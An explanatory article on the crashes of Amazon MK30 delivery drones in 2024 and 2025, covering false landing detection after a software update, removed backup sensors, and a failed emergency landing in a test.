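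Two Amazon MK30 drones crashed at a test range in Oregon on December 16, 2024, after turning off their motors in midair, which is a safe state only for a drone on the ground. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that they cut power to their propellers within minutes of each other, one at 217 feet (66 m) and the other at 183 feet (56 m). A fall from 66 m takes nearly four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the probable cause of one of the crashes was an incorrect altitude indication that resulted from a recent software update, according to RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*.

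The role of rain is less certain. DroneDJ (2025) reports that the update had made the drones' lidar sensors more sensitive, so that in rain they falsely indicated that the drones had landed, but FLYING notes that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. Either way, a cross-check against another sensor could have exposed the error. Even a barometric altimeter with 0.8 m of noise, like the one Al Tasim and Sun simulated, can distinguish a height of 66 m from ground level. The drones no longer had the backup landing sensors that might have contradicted the false reading.

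The MK30's emergency landing has also failed in a test. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes a flight on February 21, 2025, in which Amazon staff placed a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone overhead. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended to avoid it, but struck the cart. It came to rest on the ground, then took off again without a command, began to oscillate and crashed. The emergency landing worked in Texas that November, when an MK30 clipped an internet cable and landed without injuring anyone.

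In the February test, the drone landed and then took off again. Locking the motors off after every landing would have prevented the second takeoff. But such a lock has to detect the landing correctly, and a false landing detection brought down the two drones in December.
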